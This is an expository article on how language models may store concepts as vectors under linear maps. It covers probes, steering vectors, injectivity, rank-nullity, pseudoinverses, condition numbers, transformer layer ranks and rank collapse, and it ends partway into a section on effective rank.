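# Concepts as Vectors Under Linear Maps: Injectivity, Full Rank and What a Model Can Represent

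## What does it mean to say that a model stores concepts as vectors?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To compute these probabilities, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers study the inside of trained networks to work out what those numbers stand for. Much of their research assumes that a concept, such as "this text mentions cats" or "this text is in French", corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of these lists. If so, storing a concept is a linear operation, and linear algebra has exact results about what linear operations keep and lose.

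### From text to token scores

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of V entries, and is trained to predict the next one. This task does not explicitly involve concepts, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* why a model may form them anyway. A text can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in another language, and a model that represents all of these as the same thing will better predict the text that follows.

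Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this architecture in detail. For each token in the text, the network holds a vector of d numbers, which starts as an entry in a lookup table and then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the running vector. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector after a given layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the modules have added so far.

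That vector is the activation, written h. Each layer has its own h, so any statement about h is about one layer. The output layer, which follows the last layer, is a matrix W with one row of d numbers for each token. The dot product of the last layer's h with a token's row is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

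Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued in the 1980s that every neuron helps encode many concepts. If they are right, we need to study the vector h as a whole. The simplest alternative, which Bau (2024) calls the "local" view in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, is that each of the d numbers in h stands for one concept. Bau notes that some single neurons fit this view, but many others match no concept that anyone can name.

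### Three linear maps

Two vectors with the same number of entries can be added entry by entry, and a vector can be multiplied by a number. A linear map is a function f between vector spaces that preserves both operations, so f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v) and f(cu) = cf(u) for all vectors u and v and every number c. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, and every linear map from vectors with n entries to vectors with m entries is multiplication by some m × n matrix.

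The notation from here on comes largely from Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They treat a concept, which they call a "feature", as a function that gives each text a number for the strength of the concept in that text. The strength depends on the text alone, so a concept exists whether or not any model represents it. A concept also doesn't need a name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that a network uses but that don't exist in human language.

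Take a text with m concepts and write their strengths as a list z. A toy case with two concepts, "cat" and "happy", and activations of only two numbers shows all three maps at work. Let the text have strength 3 for cat and 2 for happy, so that z = (3, 2). Suppose that each unit of cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and each unit of happy adds (1, 1). Then

h = 3 · (1, 0) + 2 · (1, 1) = (5, 2).

The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are the representation vectors of the two concepts. They are the columns of the matrix A, which has d rows and m columns, and the sum above is the product h = Az.

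We can recover the strength of cat from h by multiplying h entry by entry with (1, −1) and adding the results, which gives 5 − 2 = 3. For happy, we use (0, 1), which gives 2. These two vectors are called probe vectors. They are the columns of a matrix B, and the estimated strengths are Bᵀh, where Bᵀ is B with its columns laid out as rows. The probe for cat differs from cat's representation vector, (1, 0). Reading h with (1, 0) would have given 5, because happy also contributes to the first number. The probe (1, −1) gives the correct strength because it gives 1 on the cat vector and 0 on the happy vector.

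In this example, the output vocabulary has three tokens, "purr", "smile" and "table", whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The scores Wh are 5, 2 and −3, and the softmax turns them into probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.03%.

In short:

- concepts to activation: h = Az
- activation to a probe's reading: Bᵀh
- activation to token scores: Wh

Of the three matrices, only W is part of the network, and anyone with the weights can inspect it. B is used for measurement. A researcher takes texts already labelled with the strength of a concept and fits a column of B to predict that strength from the activations. A is part of a theory about the network. A trained model does not come with a list of concepts, and whether its activations have the form Az, even approximately, is an empirical question.

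### Where the idea came from

Early evidence came from word vectors, where a model gives each word one vector regardless of context. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that a relation between words tends to correspond to a constant offset between their vectors. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) found the same pattern for capitals, where "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" gives a vector nearest to "Paris".

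In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) tested how reliably adding and subtracting word vectors completes analogies. Their test had 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, and they counted an answer as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. In one comparison, their skip-gram model got 55% of the meaning questions and 59% of the grammar questions right. That is a high rate for a method that only adds and subtracts, but the search excluded the words in the question, so a correct answer of "queen" does not mean that the computed point was closer to "queen" than to "king". Accuracy also depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, another set of word vectors, had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogies but fell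 below 30% on a larger benchmark.

Researchers then turned from word vectors to the layers inside a network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of each layer of an image model, without changing the model, and measured how accurately each classifier identified the object in the picture. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, with one slight rise in between.

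A layer can make the classes easier to separate linearly without adding information about the picture, which it can't do because it works only with what the previous layer passes on. Alain and Bengio explain this by distinguishing information from usable form. The raw bytes of an image file contain the same information as the picture of a lion, but a person on the savannah would need the picture to recognise the lion in time. Training adjusts the network to make the classes linearly separable at the final layer, and the earlier layers move towards that form as a by-product.

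The general claim later became known as the "linear representation hypothesis". Psychologists had used the phrase as early as 1976 for the idea that people place numbers along a mental line. Lee and colleagues trace its popularity in machine learning to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, which proposed that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. They count 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

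Many of those papers assume the hypothesis without testing it, and its meaning varies between papers. A strong version holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version holds that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that fails the test is not one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, concept and dataset. This seems reasonable because a concept's direction can differ between layers or languages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. Barez and colleagues similarly consider the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

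### What people call a "linear representation"

The term is confusing partly because it covers three different findings, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separate in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

One is the parallel word difference. "Woman" minus "man" points the same way as "queen" minus "king", and that shared direction stands for the concept male/female. Another is a successful probe, such as a linear function of the activation that predicts whether the output will be in English or French. The last is the steering vector, which changes one property of the output when added to the activation, ideally without changing others. Beckmann and Queloz describe a 2024 example in which Anthropic's researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and held its strength at ten times its usual maximum. When asked about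 its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) remarked that there is no obvious reason in advance why these three things should be related. He and his co-authors prove that they coincide at the output end of the model under certain conditions. Without such conditions, evidence for one is not evidence for another. A probe can detect information that the later layers never use, whereas steering tests whether changing the activation affects the output.

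A probe and a steering vector are also different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as d numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by considering a change of coordinates. If we multiply the first number of every activation in the toy case by 10, the activation (5, 2) becomes (50, 2) and the cat vector (1, 0) becomes (10, 0). The probe (1, −1) must become (0.1, −1) to still give 3. The cat vector grows while the probe shrinks, so no rule can match steering vectors to probes in all coordinate systems without further assumptions about lengths and angles.

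### Storing a concept and reading it

Garg and colleagues distinguish between how an activation is built from concepts and whether a linear probe can recover those concepts from it. Linear representation means that h = Az for some matrix A. Linear accessibility means that for each concept there is a probe vector whose reading stays within a small error ε of the concept's true strength, for every text in some specified set. Earlier work often treated these as the same. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, argued that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature directly.

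Even when linear representation holds exactly and the activation contains all the information, a linear probe may be unable to read a concept accurately. Suppose the toy case has one more concept, "night", which adds (0, 1) to the activation, and only one concept is active in each text. A cat text then gives (1, 0), a happy text (1, 1) and a night text (0, 1), or some multiple of these. The concept is cat if the second number is zero, night if the first is zero, and happy if the two are equal. This rule is simple, but it is not linear. A linear probe for cat would have to give 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on (0, 1), so it would have to be (1, 0). But that probe gives 1 on a happy text, where it should give 0. The best compromise is (2/3, −1/3), which is off by a third in each of the three cases.

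The example also requires each text to contain only one concept. If a text could contain both cat and night, its activation would be (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), the same as that of a happy text. No method, linear or nonlinear, could then distinguish the two texts by their activations. Whether a layer can hold more concepts than it has dimensions (superposition) therefore depends on which concepts occur together.

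### Two senses of "what a model can represent"

Asking what a model can represent may mean asking which inputs a map keeps distinct or which outputs it can produce. A map can do well on one and badly on the other. With three concepts and two dimensions, A can produce every possible activation, since suitable amounts of cat and night give any pair of numbers, but it gives some different texts the same activation. The output matrix W of the toy case keeps all activations distinct, because the scores for "purr" and "smile" are the two entries of h, but it can't produce every set of scores. The score for "table" always equals the score for "smile" minus the score for "purr", so no activation gives "purr", "smile" and "table" the scores 5, 2 and 0.

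With only three tokens, this last limit does not restrict the next-token probabilities, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged, which makes up for the missing scores. When V is greater than d + 1, this freedom is no longer enough, and the output layer cannot produce some probability distributions over the next token.

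## When can a linear map be undone?

Undoing a map means working out its input from its output. For the map from concepts to activations, this means recovering the strengths z from h = Az. We can do this for every z only if A is injective, meaning that different lists of strengths always give different activations.

In the toy case with three concepts, A is not injective, because a text with cat and night has the same activation as a happy text. In the order cat, night, happy, the lists of strengths for these two texts are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rows of A are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so

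Az = (z₁ + z₃, z₂ + z₃).

This gives (1, 1) for both lists.

### What the map sends to zero

The difference between those two lists is (1, 1, −1), and A sends it to (1 − 1, 1 − 1) = (0, 0). The kernel of A is the set of all lists that A sends to zero. Here it consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1), because z₁ + z₃ = 0 and z₂ + z₃ = 0 imply z₁ = z₂ = −z₃. If the lists for two texts differ by a list in the kernel, A sends both to the same output, even if the kernel list itself doesn't describe any actual text.

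A linear map A is injective exactly when its kernel contains only zero. Two lists z and z′ produce the same activation when Az = Az′, or equivalently A(z − z′) = 0, which means their difference is in the kernel. If the kernel contains only zero, then z = z′. If it also contains a nonzero list k, then A maps both k and the zero list to zero, so A is not injective.

The same argument gives all the lists that produce a given activation. We take any one of them and add each element of the kernel to it, as the University of Puget Sound's *Injective Linear Transformations* describes. For the activation (1, 1), this gives the lists (t, t, 1 − t) for every number t. The test can fail for nonlinear functions. For example, f(x) = x² sends only 0 to 0, but it sends both 3 and −3 to 9.

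### Counting dimensions

The image of A is the set of activations that A can produce. Since Az is a sum of the columns of A weighted by the strengths, the image consists of all combinations of the columns. Its dimension is the rank of A, written r. (The dimension of a space is the number of vectors in a basis, which is a list of independent vectors whose combinations make up the whole space. Vectors are independent if none of them is a combination of the others.)

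The rank–nullity theorem relates the rank to the size of the kernel:

m = r + (dimension of the kernel).

The proof follows Axler's slides *Null Spaces and Ranges*. Let u₁, …, uₖ be a basis of the kernel, and add vectors v₁, …, vₛ to get a basis of the whole m-dimensional space, so that k + s = m. To prove that s = r, it is enough to show that Av₁, …, Avₛ form a basis of the image.

The combinations of Av₁, …, Avₛ make up the image, because every z is a combination of the u's and v's, and A sends the u's to zero. These vectors are also independent. If c₁Av₁ + … + cₛAvₛ = 0, then A sends c₁v₁ + … + cₛvₛ to zero, so this sum lies in the kernel and is a combination of the u's. But the u's and v's together are independent, so every c is zero.

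In the toy case, the theorem reads 3 = 2 + 1. For a matrix with d rows and m columns, it has three consequences:

- A is injective exactly when r = m. The image lies in a space of d dimensions, so this requires m ≤ d.
- A is surjective, meaning that it can produce every activation, exactly when r = d. The rank is at most m, so this requires d ≤ m.
- A is invertible, meaning that it is both injective and surjective, exactly when m = d = r.

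Suppose a layer has 4,000 dimensions and 5,000 concepts can take any strengths independently of each other. The kernel then has at least 1,000 dimensions, whatever representation vectors the network uses. The independence assumption is essential because a map with a large kernel can still keep a limited set of inputs distinct, such as texts in which few concepts are active, as long as no two of those inputs differ by an element of the kernel.

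Equal dimensions are not enough for invertibility. *The Fundamental Theorem of Linear Algebra* (Strang, 1993) uses the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) as an example. If we read it as a map from two concepts to two dimensions, the representation vectors are (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the second is twice the first. Strengths of (2, 0) and (0, 1) therefore both give the activation (2, 6). The rank is 1, the kernel is the set of multiples of (2, −1), and the matrix can produce only multiples of (1, 3), so the map is neither injective nor surjective. A square matrix that lacks one of these properties always lacks the other, because r = m and r = d are the same condition when m = d.

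### Why "full rank" is ambiguous

A matrix has full rank if its rank equals the smaller of d and m, the largest value its shape allows. For a square matrix, this means it is invertible. For a rectangular matrix, it means the map is injective if the output space has more dimensions than the input space, and surjective if it has fewer.

The toy matrix with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) has rank 2, which is full rank for its shape, but it gives a happy text the same activation as a text with cat and night. Its transpose, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), also has rank 2 and also counts as full rank, and it keeps all its inputs distinct. A reader who learns only that a matrix has full rank can't tell whether it loses information without also knowing its shape. It is clearer to specify full column rank or full row rank:

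| | Full column rank | Full row rank | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | r = m | r = d | r = m = d |
| Shape | d ≥ m | d ≤ m | d = m |
| The map is | injective | surjective | invertible |
| Number of lists z with Az = h | at most one | at least one | exactly one |

The output layer W usually has far more rows than columns, because there are more tokens than dimensions. If W has full rank, it therefore has full column rank, and different activations always give different token scores.

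A rectangular matrix can never be invertible, because either the matrix or its transpose must have a nonzero vector in its kernel (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Left and Right Inverses; Pseudoinverse*, 2011).

### What a probe can still read

A map that isn't injective may still preserve much of the information in its input. In the toy case, the first entry of the activation is z₁ + z₃, so the probe (1, 0) gives the combined strength of cat and happy exactly, even though no probe can separate them. We can determine which quantities such a map preserves.

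A linear probe b recovers a linear quantity c·z = c₁z₁ + … + cₘzₘ exactly from Az if b·(Az) = c·z for every z. Such a probe exists if and only if c lies in the row space of A, the set of all linear combinations of A's rows.

To prove this, we move A to the other side of the dot product: b·(Az) = (Aᵀb)·z. This equals c·z for every z exactly when Aᵀb = c, as we can check by trying each z that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Since Aᵀb is the sum of the rows of A weighted by the entries of b, a suitable probe b exists exactly when c is a weighted sum of the rows, and the entries of b are the weights.

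For example, the difference between cat and night, z₁ − z₂, has c = (1, −1, 0). This is the first row of the toy matrix minus the second, so the probe is (1, −1). The strength of cat alone has c = (1, 0, 0). The only combination of rows that matches the first two entries is the first row itself, which is (1, 0, 1), so no linear probe can read cat exactly for every z. The same is true of night and happy.

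Checking c against the kernel is often easier. If Ak = 0, then the dot product of k with each row of A is zero, so the kernel consists of exactly those lists that are perpendicular to the row space. The lecture notes *The Four Subspaces Theorem* prove that, conversely, a list lies in the row space exactly when it is perpendicular to everything in the kernel. For cat, (1, 0, 0)·(1, 1, −1) = 1, so cat is not in the row space.

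This version of the criterion also shows that nonlinear methods don't help here. If c·k is not zero for some k in the kernel, then z and z + k have the same activation but different values of c·z, so no method can recover c·z from the activation alone. When every list z is possible, a linear probe can therefore read any linear quantity that any other method can. Nonlinear methods can read additional linear quantities only when the inputs are restricted, as in the earlier example of texts with only one concept each.

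A single concept can be recovered if and only if its representation vector is not a linear combination of the others. If it is, moving every term to one side of the equation gives an element of the kernel with a non-zero entry for that concept. Suppose we give the toy activations a third number and add a concept "French" with the representation vector (1, 0, 1), while the other three concepts contribute nothing to the third number. The probe (0, 0, 1) then reads French exactly, although cat, night and happy are as hard to separate as before. A layer can therefore lose information about some concepts and none about others.

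### Left inverses and the pseudoinverse

When A is injective, it has a left inverse, which is a matrix L such that LAz = z for every z. Each row of L is a probe for one concept, so L plays the part of Bᵀ. One formula for it is

L = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

The formula requires AᵀA to be invertible, and Strang shows that it is. If AᵀAz = 0, then z·(AᵀAz) = 0. This number is the squared length of Az, so Az = 0, and z = 0 because A is injective. The square matrix AᵀA therefore has only zero in its kernel, so it is invertible.

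If the activation has more dimensions than there are concepts, A has many left inverses. Columbia University's *Inverse matrices* gives an example that we can read as two concepts with the representation vectors (−3, 4, 1) and (−4, 6, 1). One left inverse has the rows (−11, −10, 16)/9 and (7, 8, −11)/9. Another has the rows (0, −1/2, 3) and (0, 1/2, −2). Both recover the two strengths exactly, and the formula gives the first.

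They differ once the activation contains something besides these two concepts. The direction (2, 1, 2) is perpendicular to both representation vectors, so no combination of the concepts has any component along it. If a disturbance adds (0.2, 0.1, 0.2) to the activation, the formula's probes give the same readings as before, while the other two are off by 0.55 and −0.35. The formula in effect replaces h with the nearest activation the concepts could have produced, then inverts that. Its probes are also the shortest that recover the concepts, which makes them the least sensitive to random noise of equal strength in every direction.

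In a trained network, though, the rest of the activation may well consist of other concepts. Suppose a third concept adds (1, 0, 0) to the activation. The second left inverse doesn't use the first number, so its readings don't change, but the formula's reading of the first concept is off by 11/9 for each unit of the third. Two probes for a concept can therefore point in different directions and both be exact on the same set of texts. Which is better depends on what else the activations contain.

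When A has full row rank but more columns than rows, it has no left inverse, but it does have right inverses, such as R = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. For any activation h, A(Rh) = h, so Rh is a list that could have produced h, though it may not be the one that did.

Every matrix A has a pseudoinverse, written A⁺. Higham (2023), in *What Is the Pseudoinverse of a Matrix?*, credits it to Eliakim Moore in 1920 and, independently, to Roger Penrose in 1955. A⁺ agrees with the left-inverse formula when A has full column rank, with the right-inverse formula when A has full row rank, and with the ordinary inverse when A has both. For any h, A⁺h is the shortest of the lists z that bring Az as close to h as possible.

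In the toy case, the rows of A⁺ are

- cat: (2/3, −1/3)
- night: (−1/3, 2/3)
- happy: (1/3, 1/3).

The first row of the pseudoinverse A⁺ is the compromise probe for cat from the earlier example. Applied to the activation (1, 1), A⁺ gives strengths of 1/3 for cat, 1/3 for night and 2/3 for happy. This is the shortest of the lists (t, t, 1 − t), but neither of the two texts we began with has these strengths. The sums that A preserves are still correct, since cat plus happy and night plus happy both equal 1. In general, A⁺A keeps the part of z that lies in the row space and sets the part in the kernel to zero. Strang describes this as inverting A where it can be inverted, because A never sends two different lists in its row space to the same activation.

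### Two maps in sequence

A network applies many maps one after another. If a second matrix M, such as the output layer W or a matrix in a later layer, acts on the activation, the strengths z become MAz. The combined map MA is injective exactly when A is injective and the kernel of M meets the image of A only at zero.

For the proof, suppose both conditions hold and MAz = 0. Then Az is in both the kernel of M and the image of A, so Az = 0, and z = 0 because A is injective. Conversely, if A is not injective, it sends some non-zero z to zero, and so does MA. If some non-zero activation Az is in the kernel of M, then MAz = 0 for a non-zero z, so MA is not injective.

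The University of Puget Sound textbook proves that applying two injective maps in sequence gives an injective map. But the combined map can be injective even if M is not. Suppose A represents two concepts as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If M deletes the third number of the activation, it has a nonzero kernel but loses nothing about these concepts. If M deletes the second number instead, its kernel lies inside the image of A and the second concept disappears. A large kernel in a layer's matrix is therefore not evidence of lost concepts unless we also know which activations reach that matrix.

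Applying the rank–nullity theorem to M on the image of A alone shows how much is lost:

rank of MA = rank of A − dimension of the overlap between the kernel of M and the image of A.

The rank can therefore stay the same or fall from one map to the next, but it can't rise. The output matrix of the earlier toy case has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Applying it after the three-concept A gives a 3 × 3 matrix with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). There are three concepts and three scores, but the combined matrix has rank 2 because the activation between them has only two numbers. Making later layers wider can't restore a distinction that a narrow layer has removed.

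Transformer modules add their output to the running vector h instead of replacing it. If a module only multiplied h by a square matrix M, the new vector would be h + Mh. This is zero for a non-zero h only if Mh = −h, so M can have very low rank without the step losing information. Real modules also contain nonlinear operations, and these rank conditions don't apply directly to those.

Higham warns that applying the pseudoinverses of a sequence of maps in reverse order does not generally give the pseudoinverse of their product. For A followed by M, it does if both have rank d, the dimension of the space between them, which means that A is surjective and M is injective.

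### Why invertible matrices can still fail under noise

A d × d matrix filled with random numbers from a continuous distribution, such as independent draws from a normal distribution, is invertible with probability one. We can see this by drawing the columns one at a time. The first column is almost certainly not zero. The combinations of k independent columns, with k less than d, form a k-dimensional subspace. This subspace has no volume in d dimensions, just as a line has no area in a plane, so the next column falls inside it with probability zero. All d columns are therefore independent with probability one, which makes the matrix invertible.

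A random square matrix is invertible with probability 1 if its entries are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, but not if they can take only a few values. If each entry of a 2 × 2 matrix is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the matrix is singular (not invertible) half the time. When the entries vary finely, a matrix is very unlikely to be exactly singular, and rounding errors alone usually give a computed matrix full rank even if it approximates one of much lower rank. Finding that a matrix has full rank therefore tells us very little. Singular matrices have no volume among all square matrices, but the matrices close to them do, so a random matrix can be nearly singular.

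To measure closeness, we need the singular values. Strang explains that for every matrix we can choose perpendicular input directions vᵢ of length 1 that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions uᵢ, also of length 1, with each one multiplied by a number σᵢ:

Avᵢ = σᵢuᵢ.

These numbers are the singular values, and the rank is how many of them are nonzero. To undo the map along one of these directions, we divide by σᵢ, so an error of size ε in the activation becomes an error of size ε/σᵢ in the strengths. If σᵢ is tiny but not zero, we can still undo the map along that direction, but doing so greatly magnifies any noise.

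The condition number of an injective map is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Notes from the University of Connecticut describe it as the ratio of the greatest stretching to the least, which is infinite for a singular matrix. It limits how much a relative error can grow. An error δ in h causes an error of length at most |δ|/σ_min in z, and |h| is at most σ_max|z|, so

relative error in z ≤ condition number × relative error in h.

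The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.001) is invertible. Its singular values are about 2.0005 and 0.0005, so its condition number is about 4,000. The two probes are the rows of its inverse, (1001, −1000) and (−1000, 1000). Strengths of (1, 1) give the activation (2, 2.001). If noise adds 0.01 to the second number, the probes return −9 and 11. An error of about 0.35% in the activation causes an error of 1,000% in the strengths.

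The sum of the two concepts is easy to read. The first number of the activation is exactly z₁ + z₂, so the probe (1, 0) gives the sum, and noise of 0.01 changes it by at most 0.01. Only the difference between the two concepts is highly sensitive to noise. The row-space criterion separates the linear quantities that a probe can read from those it can't. But with noise, readability is a matter of degree, and a quantity that depends on a direction with a small singular value may be unreadable in practice.

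A similar example from the University of Pisa replaces 1.001 with 1.00001. The condition number is then about 400,000, and a 0.00007% error in the output leads to a 14% error in the recovered input. The number of digits of precision that could be lost grows with the logarithm of the condition number, according to *Turing's Condition Number*. A condition number of 4,000 could mean losing about 3.6 decimal digits.

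The condition number also measures how close a matrix is to being singular. Higham (2020) states in *What Is a Condition Number?* that the reciprocal of the condition number is the relative distance to the nearest singular matrix. Changing each of the four entries by about 0.00025 is enough to make the example with 1.001 singular. Rounding can also make it exactly singular. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so 1.001 rounds to 1.

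A large condition number does not always indicate a problem, because it depends on the units in which we measure the concepts. If one concept adds (1, 0) and another adds (0, 0.001), the condition number is 1,000. Measuring the second concept in units a thousand times larger reduces it to 1 without changing any activations. For examples of this kind, Higham recommends componentwise condition numbers, which take account of the size of each entry. Rescaling does not remove the noise, so the second concept is still hard to read if its total contribution to the activation is smaller than the noise. Rescaling also does not help in the example with 1.001, where the two representation vectors have almost the same length and are less than 0.03 degrees apart.

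## Do the linear maps inside trained networks have full rank?

The designers of a transformer choose the size of every matrix before training, so we can tell from the sizes alone which maps could be injective. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers. This gives the following limits:

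| Map | Numbers in | Numbers out | Highest possible rank | Smallest possible kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 128,256 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 124,160 |
| One attention head, from values to output | 4,096 | 4,096 | 128 | 3,968 |
| Into the feed-forward layer | 4,096 | 14,336 | 4,096 | 0 |
| Out of the feed-forward layer | 14,336 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 10,240 |

Only the map into the feed-forward layer (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) can be injective on its whole input space. Whether the other maps lose information in practice depends on the inputs they receive.

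### Embeddings, attention heads and feed-forward layers

The lookup table at the start of the network is a linear map if we write each token as a list of V numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The map can't be injective on all lists of V numbers, but the model only receives lists with a single 1. The difference between two of these lists is in the kernel only if the two tokens have the same vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that someone could set two token vectors equal by hand, and the model would then treat the two tokens as the same. With random initialisation and standard training, the probability that two token vectors are equal is zero.

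An attention head multiplies the activation at each position by a value matrix, which turns 4,096 numbers into 128. It then takes a weighted average of the results over the current and earlier positions, and an output matrix turns the average back into 4,096 numbers. Since everything passes through 128 numbers, the combined map has rank at most 128. For a fixed set of weights, one head can therefore copy at most 128 independent linear quantities from one position to another.

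Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads of dimension 128, and 32 × 128 = 4,096, so the heads together could write to every direction of the activation. But a layer can copy at most 1,024 linear quantities from any one position, because each group of four heads shares a value matrix, and the eight value matrices have 128 dimensions each.

The feed-forward layer expands the activation to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to 4,096. This projection has a kernel of at least 10,240 dimensions, but its inputs come from activations with only 4,096 numbers, so they fill only a small, usually curved, part of the 14,336-dimensional space. We can't tell from rank alone whether the projection sends two of these inputs to the same output. The nonlinear function can also lose information. For example, the common function ReLU replaces every negative number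 with zero.

Before each module, a normalisation step divides the activation by the square root of the mean of its squared entries. The toy activations (5, 2), with cat strength 3 and happy strength 2, and (10, 4), with strengths 6 and 4, both become about (1.31, 0.53). Normalisation keeps the ratio of the strengths but discards their scale, apart from a trace left by a tiny constant that implementations add before dividing. An older version, layer normalisation, also subtracts the mean of the entries, so it loses any amount added equally to all of them.

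Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, notes that most of a transformer's components are not injective, but that a whole model almost certainly gives different outputs for different inputs from a finite dataset.

### What the residual connection preserves

In models such as GPT-2 and Llama, each module works on a normalised copy of the running vector h and adds its output to the original through a residual, or skip, connection. As the previous section showed, if the module is a single matrix M, the sum h + Mh loses information only if Mh = −h for some non-zero h, that is, if M has the eigenvalue −1.

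The simplest case is a module of rank one. It reads a single number from h with a probe v and writes that number along a direction u, so the new vector is

h′ = h + (v·h)u.

Taking the dot product of h′ with v gives v·h′ = (1 + v·u)(v·h). Unless v·u = −1, we can divide by 1 + v·u to find v·h, then subtract (v·h)u from h′ to recover h. The step as a whole is then injective, even though the module's kernel has d − 1 dimensions.

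In the toy case, the probe v = (1, −1) gives the strength of cat, which is 3 in the activation (5, 2). If u is (−1, 0), the negative of cat's representation vector, then v·u = −1 and the new activation is (2, 2). This is the activation of a text with happy at strength 2 and no cat, so the module has erased the concept. If u is (−0.9, 0), the new activation is (2.3, 2) and the probe gives 0.3. We can still recover the original strength by multiplying by 10, but this also multiplies any noise by 10.

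A module of rank r can erase at most r dimensions in this way. If the step sends h to zero, then h = −Mh, so h lies in the image of M, which has only r dimensions. One head in Llama-3.1-8B can therefore remove at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions when it acts on the activation at its own position with a fixed weight.

A similar argument covers the nonlinear feed-forward layer. If the layer computes f(h) and the residual connection adds h, two different activations h and k produce the same output only if f(h) − f(k) = k − h, which means the layer exactly cancels their difference. This is impossible if f always changes by less than its input does. Trained layers need not satisfy that condition, so the argument shows that the residual connection can keep all different activations distinct, but doesn't guarantee it.

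### Rank collapse without skip connections

A well-known theoretical result describes how attention without skip connections affects the rank of the matrix X, whose rows are the activations of all the tokens in one text. If X has rank one and its rows are identical, the activations no longer distinguish one position from another.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, studied networks made only of attention layers. They wrote each row of the activation matrix X as a vector x, shared by all tokens, plus a row of a matrix R of differences. A head computes its attention weights by applying the softmax to scores, and adding the same amount to all the scores for one position doesn't change that position's weights. After removing such amounts, the only part of the scores that varies from position to position is a product RMRᵀ, where the matrix M comes from the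 head's learned parameters. If R is small, this product is of order R², so all positions average the tokens with nearly the same set of weights, and the remaining differences in the output are of order R³.

Repeating this over L layers with one head each gives the bound

size of R after L layers ≤ (4β/√q)^((3^L − 1)/2) × (initial size of R)^(3^L),

where β limits the size of the weight matrices and q is the width of the head's queries. If the factor in the first bracket is 1 and R starts at size 0.1, the bound falls to 0.001 after one layer and to one billionth after two. It guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and differences, but Dong and colleagues saw collapse well outside that range in their experiments.

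Skip connections can prevent this collapse by giving the input a path that bypasses every layer. Dong and colleagues prove that, for infinitely many weight settings, the differences between tokens never fall below their starting size, however deep the network is. They also found that feed-forward layers can slow the collapse.

They were wrong to claim that layer normalisation plays no role. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) describes a later proof that attention with layer normalisation can settle at any rank from one to full. Normalisation still can't reliably replace skip connections, since *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) proves that attention with layer normalisation alone collapses exponentially fast under certain conditions. Adding a hidden state to the attention mechanism can also limit the collapse without skip connections, according to *On the Role of Hidden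 States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025).

### Effective rank

Trained transformers have skip connections, and their activations usually have full exact rank for the same reason that a random matrix is almost always invertible. Researchers therefore measure how evenly the singular values are distributed. They usually stack many activation vectors as the rows of a matrix and subtract the mean vector from each row, so that the square of each singular value is proportional to the variance along one direction.

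Roy and Vetterli proposed the most common measure in 2007. We divide each singular value by their sum, pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σᵣ), and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

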